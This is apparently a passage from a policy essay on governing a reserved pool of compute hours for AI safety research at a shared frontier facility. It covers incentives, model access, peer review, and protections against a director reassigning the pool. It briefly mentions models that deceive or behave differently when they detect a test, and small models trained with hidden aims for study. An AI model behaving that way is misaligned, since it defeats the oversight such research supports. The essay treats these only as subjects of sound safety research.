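Releasing the hours to everyone would also give managers a bad incentive. They control security checks, model access and technical help, so they could gain chips for the next model by being slow to help safety teams. Returning the hours to the safety pool would remove that incentive.

Other safety teams can use the returned hours only if they get them early enough. To use 5 million hours between 1 October and the end of the year, they would need about 2,260 more chips in constant use. The whole safety pool uses about 2,280 on average, so usage would have to roughly double. If the facility recovered the hours on 1 July, they would need only about 1,130 more. An early review of slow projects and a ranked reserve list would therefore matter as much as the rule about who gets the returned hours.

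Some hours would probably still go to waste. At an assumed price of £2 per hour, 5 million idle hours would cost £10 million, which the facility's funders would find hard to defend. As a reasonable compromise, the facility could offer idle hours to safety teams first and lend any that remain to capability teams near the end of the year. It would return these hours to safety teams from the following year's capability allocation. Managers could then keep the chips in use but would gain nothing in the long run by delaying safety projects.

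### What makes an award usable

An award of 200,000 hours does little for a team if its jobs wait behind everyone else's. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the country's shared research computers, gives jobs from its reviewed awards higher priority than jobs from researchers without an award. A shared AI facility could do the same and publish typical waiting times for safety jobs and for capability jobs. It would also have to favour large jobs less than Summit did.

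Managers might also give safety teams older chips. If these worked half as fast, 20 million hours on them would equal only 10 million on the newest ones. The Canadian alliance measures GPU requests in a unit that gives faster chips more weight, and a charter could define the safety pool in a similar way. Some experiments also need chips with enough memory or fast enough connections to run the newest model at all. Gan quotes a warning by Anthropic that leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit the company poorly if its needs change. Safety teams could have the same problem if they inherited a cluster built for another purpose.

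The award also has to come with the right model access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that keeping models closed makes it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research. LessWrong's page *Third-party model access* (last edited July 2026) uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what company employees and outsiders can do with a model, and suggests that the gap may widen.

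Outsiders' access to models varied widely between AI companies in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models, while Google and xAI had published only the weights of less capable models. OpenAI let the public fine-tune models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic had given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. His access may have been very useful, but it does not help other researchers who need the same access.

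At a shared facility, one decision could cover a team's compute hours, choice of model and level of access. Otherwise a team might win enough compute to study a model's internal activations but receive permission only to send queries. Mozilla also recommends clear and stable model versions. A facility could promise to keep each team's model version available until its award ends.

The facility should publish the hours awarded, delivered, recovered and lent for each pool, so that outsiders can tell whether it keeps these promises. Lavinda notes that equal awards can lead to unequal access, because universities with established contracts and security reviews can use an award routinely, while the first winner at another university has to find or create a route to approval as the award runs down. The facility could reduce this inequality by starting the award period when the team first gains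 access and setting a latest start date. In its *New Project Approval Form*, the Center for AI Safety asks teams that use its computing cluster to acknowledge it in their papers and let it feature their work on its website. Recording results this way takes little effort, though it misses experiments that nobody publishes.

### Who would review the proposals

Most scientists at a frontier developer would probably work on capability. If a tenth of them worked on safety and managers chose a panel of seven at random, the panel would have a 48 per cent chance of including no safety researcher (0.9⁷). It might sincerely prefer projects that make models more reliable and useful to ones that look for deception. If a fixed pool of hours were reserved for safety research, such a panel could still choose the wrong safety projects but could not give the hours to other work.

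A separate safety panel drawn mostly from outside the facility would largely solve this problem. Under NRAO's *Conflicts and Confidentiality in the Review Process*, reviewers have a potential conflict of interest if they belong to an applying team or work in the same department as its leader. If the AI facility counted as one department, this rule would stop its staff from reviewing each other's proposals.

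It might be hard to find enough outside reviewers. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* says that leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, so many of the best-qualified reviewers work for companies that might compete with the facility. If teams request 60 million hours in proposals averaging 200,000 hours, the panel will receive 300 proposals. Reviewing each one ten times would take 150 people reading 20 proposals apiece.

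Not all reviewers would need to be alignment specialists. Statisticians and security researchers could judge whether an experiment would answer its question, while a smaller group of specialists judged whether the question mattered for safety. The Alignment Project's first round received applications from 466 institutions, which suggests that many researchers outside the AI companies know enough to help.

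The facility could also send fewer proposals to peer review. The Canadian alliance sets a minimum size for requests to its main competition, partly to limit how many need peer review. A hundred small awards of 10,000 hours each, made after a brief staff check, would use only 1 million of the 12 million hours set aside for reviewed projects.

Applicants could review each other, as they do at ALMA. Every proposal would then come with a reviewer who works on safety, though not necessarily a qualified one. Arbuzov and colleagues report that about a fifth of submissions to the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026 had no author who met the conference's standard for reviewers. In a small pool, applicants would also have more to gain by marking down rivals. Under the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, officials reject the application of anyone who gives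 consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores. This may deter crude sabotage, but a clever rival could still justify a low score with a plausible review.

Las Cumbres Observatory had a large panel of experts from its own community review most proposals from 2023 to 2024, with each expert reading a few in their field. It switched to a committee for the first semester of 2025 and gives no reason for the change. A facility can evidently try one method and then move to another. A small committee of outsiders would probably suit a safety pool better at first than review by applicants, because its members could question safety claims in discussion and would have less to gain from the result.

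### Relabelled work and secret proposals

A reserved pool gives capability teams a reason to describe their projects as safety research. Reviewers will not catch every case, and genuine safety research also advances capability somewhat. At the spillover ratio the AI Futures Project assumes, 20 million hours of safety research would advance capability as much as 4 million hours of capability research, which is small compared with the 80 million hours capability teams already have. A greater danger is that large training projects with weak safety justifications would fill the pool.

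The facility could have two people check each proposal's eligibility before anyone ranks it, with a third deciding if they disagreed. The applicant would state which risk the project might reduce, what result would count as success and who else could use the method. The AI Futures Project's publication rule would also discourage ineligible proposals. These measures would not settle the hardest cases, such as the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to build. A cap on each project's share of the compute pool would at least limit the harm from a wrong decision.

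Secrecy complicates peer review. A proposal may describe an unreleased model or a working method of defeating its safeguards, and the facility would not want dozens of outsiders to read it. The UK guidance forbids applicant reviewers to share proposals or enter them into AI tools, and asks them to destroy any copies securely. These rules are enough for ordinary research ideas, but they rely on reviewers to comply and would not protect the details of a dangerous attack.

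Applicants could put the scientific question in a main proposal and the sensitive details in an annex that only a few vetted reviewers could read. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a network to check the confidential evidence behind published safety claims, and this network could also supply reviewers for the annexes. It would include national AI safety institutes, trusted university laboratories and independent evaluators such as METR. Each case would go to the member with the most relevant expertise and free capacity, or to two members jointly if there was no clear match.

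The network would need enough members willing to do the work, and the proposal includes a third-year review that could scale it back if too few took part. For a shared facility, some of these organisations would themselves be applicants. Having fewer reviewers would also make judgements noisier. The main proposal should therefore contain as much as possible, so that a larger group can make most of the scientific judgements.

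### Speed

Webb's five-month wait for a decision would be too long for many AI experiments, but several funders review proposals much faster. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asks for a one-page summary for its *Safety Research Grants* and promises a review within a week of the deadline. For *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, EuroHPC JU combines technical and peer review and promises access within a month of each cut-off date, with awards lasting six months. By contrast, Foresight Institute estimates three months for review under *Local Compute*, a call for grant proposals due in October 2026, first in-house and then by technical advisers.

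These are promises, not records of performance, and the faster schemes may receive fewer or simpler proposals. EuroHPC also makes awards in order of arrival, which favours early proposals, as PRACE's fast track did. Still, monthly or quarterly rounds seem feasible for most of the 12 million hours. The 4 million hours for urgent work would cover experiments that cannot wait a month. The facility could also approve some tests before the model to be tested exists.

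### When the director wants the chips

The most serious objection is that a director under competitive pressure could take the pool, and a review committee could not stop this. In CFG's plan, the executive director can override and dismiss the other directors, including the research director who appoints the expert panels. A panel that protested would be appealing to people the executive director could dismiss.

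The best reply is to put the pool beyond the director's authority. A charter could require the consent of the member states, or of an outside safety body, before anyone reduced it. Under CFG's plan, the member states' board appoints and can replace the executive director, so it could enforce such a rule. CFG also proposes a separate board that would audit the institution and publish part of its findings, free from management's influence. An auditor could easily check a numerical minimum. The AI Futures Project argues that limits on compute are harder to abuse than case-by-case judgements of risk, because a breach is clearer. It was writing about governments that might favour a company or accept a bribe, but the same reasoning applies to a director's excuses for reducing the pool.

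The charter could also let the director borrow time from the safety pool, so that an emergency would not force a choice between breaking the rules and losing an expensive training run. It might allow loans of up to 2 million hours if the director announced each one within a week and repaid it within a year.

These rules would not help if the member states wanted a stronger model more than safety research. Reducing the compute reserved for safety might not break any promise, either. Under Brundage's plan, the project can start moving compute from automated safety research to capability research and frontier models once it has laid its security and safety foundations. That might be sensible if the safety problems had become easier to manage. A charter should therefore state in advance what evidence would justify a reduction, and assign the judgment to someone other than the people building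 the next model.

An independent organisation could instead own the safety chips. About 2,300 would supply 20 million hours a year. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* describes a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips set up for safety research. Running constantly, they would supply about 2.2 million hours a year. No capability manager can reassign them. However, the A100 is an older chip, and according to the undated application form, the centre was not accepting applications. Separate ownership would not secure access to the facility's models, so the owner would also need a binding agreement for that access.

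Independent administration is a weaker form of the same protection. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors fund the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, but a separate organisation, Meridian Prime, runs it. The companies can still choose not to contribute again. The fund's most recent call for proposals closed in January 2025.

### Peer review, a director's budget and block grants

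Peer review suits projects that researchers can describe clearly in advance and that can wait for a decision. For example, a team might want to compare, on the same model, several ways of detecting deception, repeat another laboratory's result, or test whether a method still works on larger models. Reviewers can judge whether such an experiment has adequate controls and requests a reasonable number of chips. Review also lets researchers outside the facility gain access without knowing its managers. But reviewers may pass over ideas they disagree about.

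A safety director with a separate budget could act faster and take more risks than a review committee. If a model began to behave differently when it detected a test, the director could assign chips the same day, move engineers from another project and change the experiment after seeing the first results. This arrangement would also suit work that has to happen during a training run, and speculative ideas that a committee would probably reject.

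But a director may favour friends, familiar methods or results that won't embarrass anyone. The budget may also depend on the director's standing with other executives, as Kahn's sources said it did for Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI. In the illustrative allocation, a safety director would control only the 4 million hours set aside for urgent work, and reviewers would examine the awards afterwards.

Standing block grants suit groups that run many small experiments and cannot predict their needs months ahead. Interpretability researchers often work this way, because they choose the next test after seeing an unexpected pattern in a model's activations. So do teams that train small models to have hidden aims and then try to detect those aims. A group with a block grant of 500,000 hours could start each experiment without a new proposal, plan a doctoral project and keep engineers who know the facility's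 software.

Block grants are risky because the same groups may keep them forever. Synchrotron partners have to show every few years that they still need their time, and safety groups could do the same. A review every two years would be frequent enough to remove inactive groups without cutting off most experiments halfway. Even then, only eight groups would hold block grants, so newcomers would need the reviewed projects as a route to getting one.

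The split of 12, 4 and 4 million hours is a starting point. If urgent requests regularly used up their share by spring while reviewed projects left hours unused, the facility could move some hours from the projects to the requests. The safety panel, rather than the facility's director, should approve such changes, and the total should never fall below 20 million.
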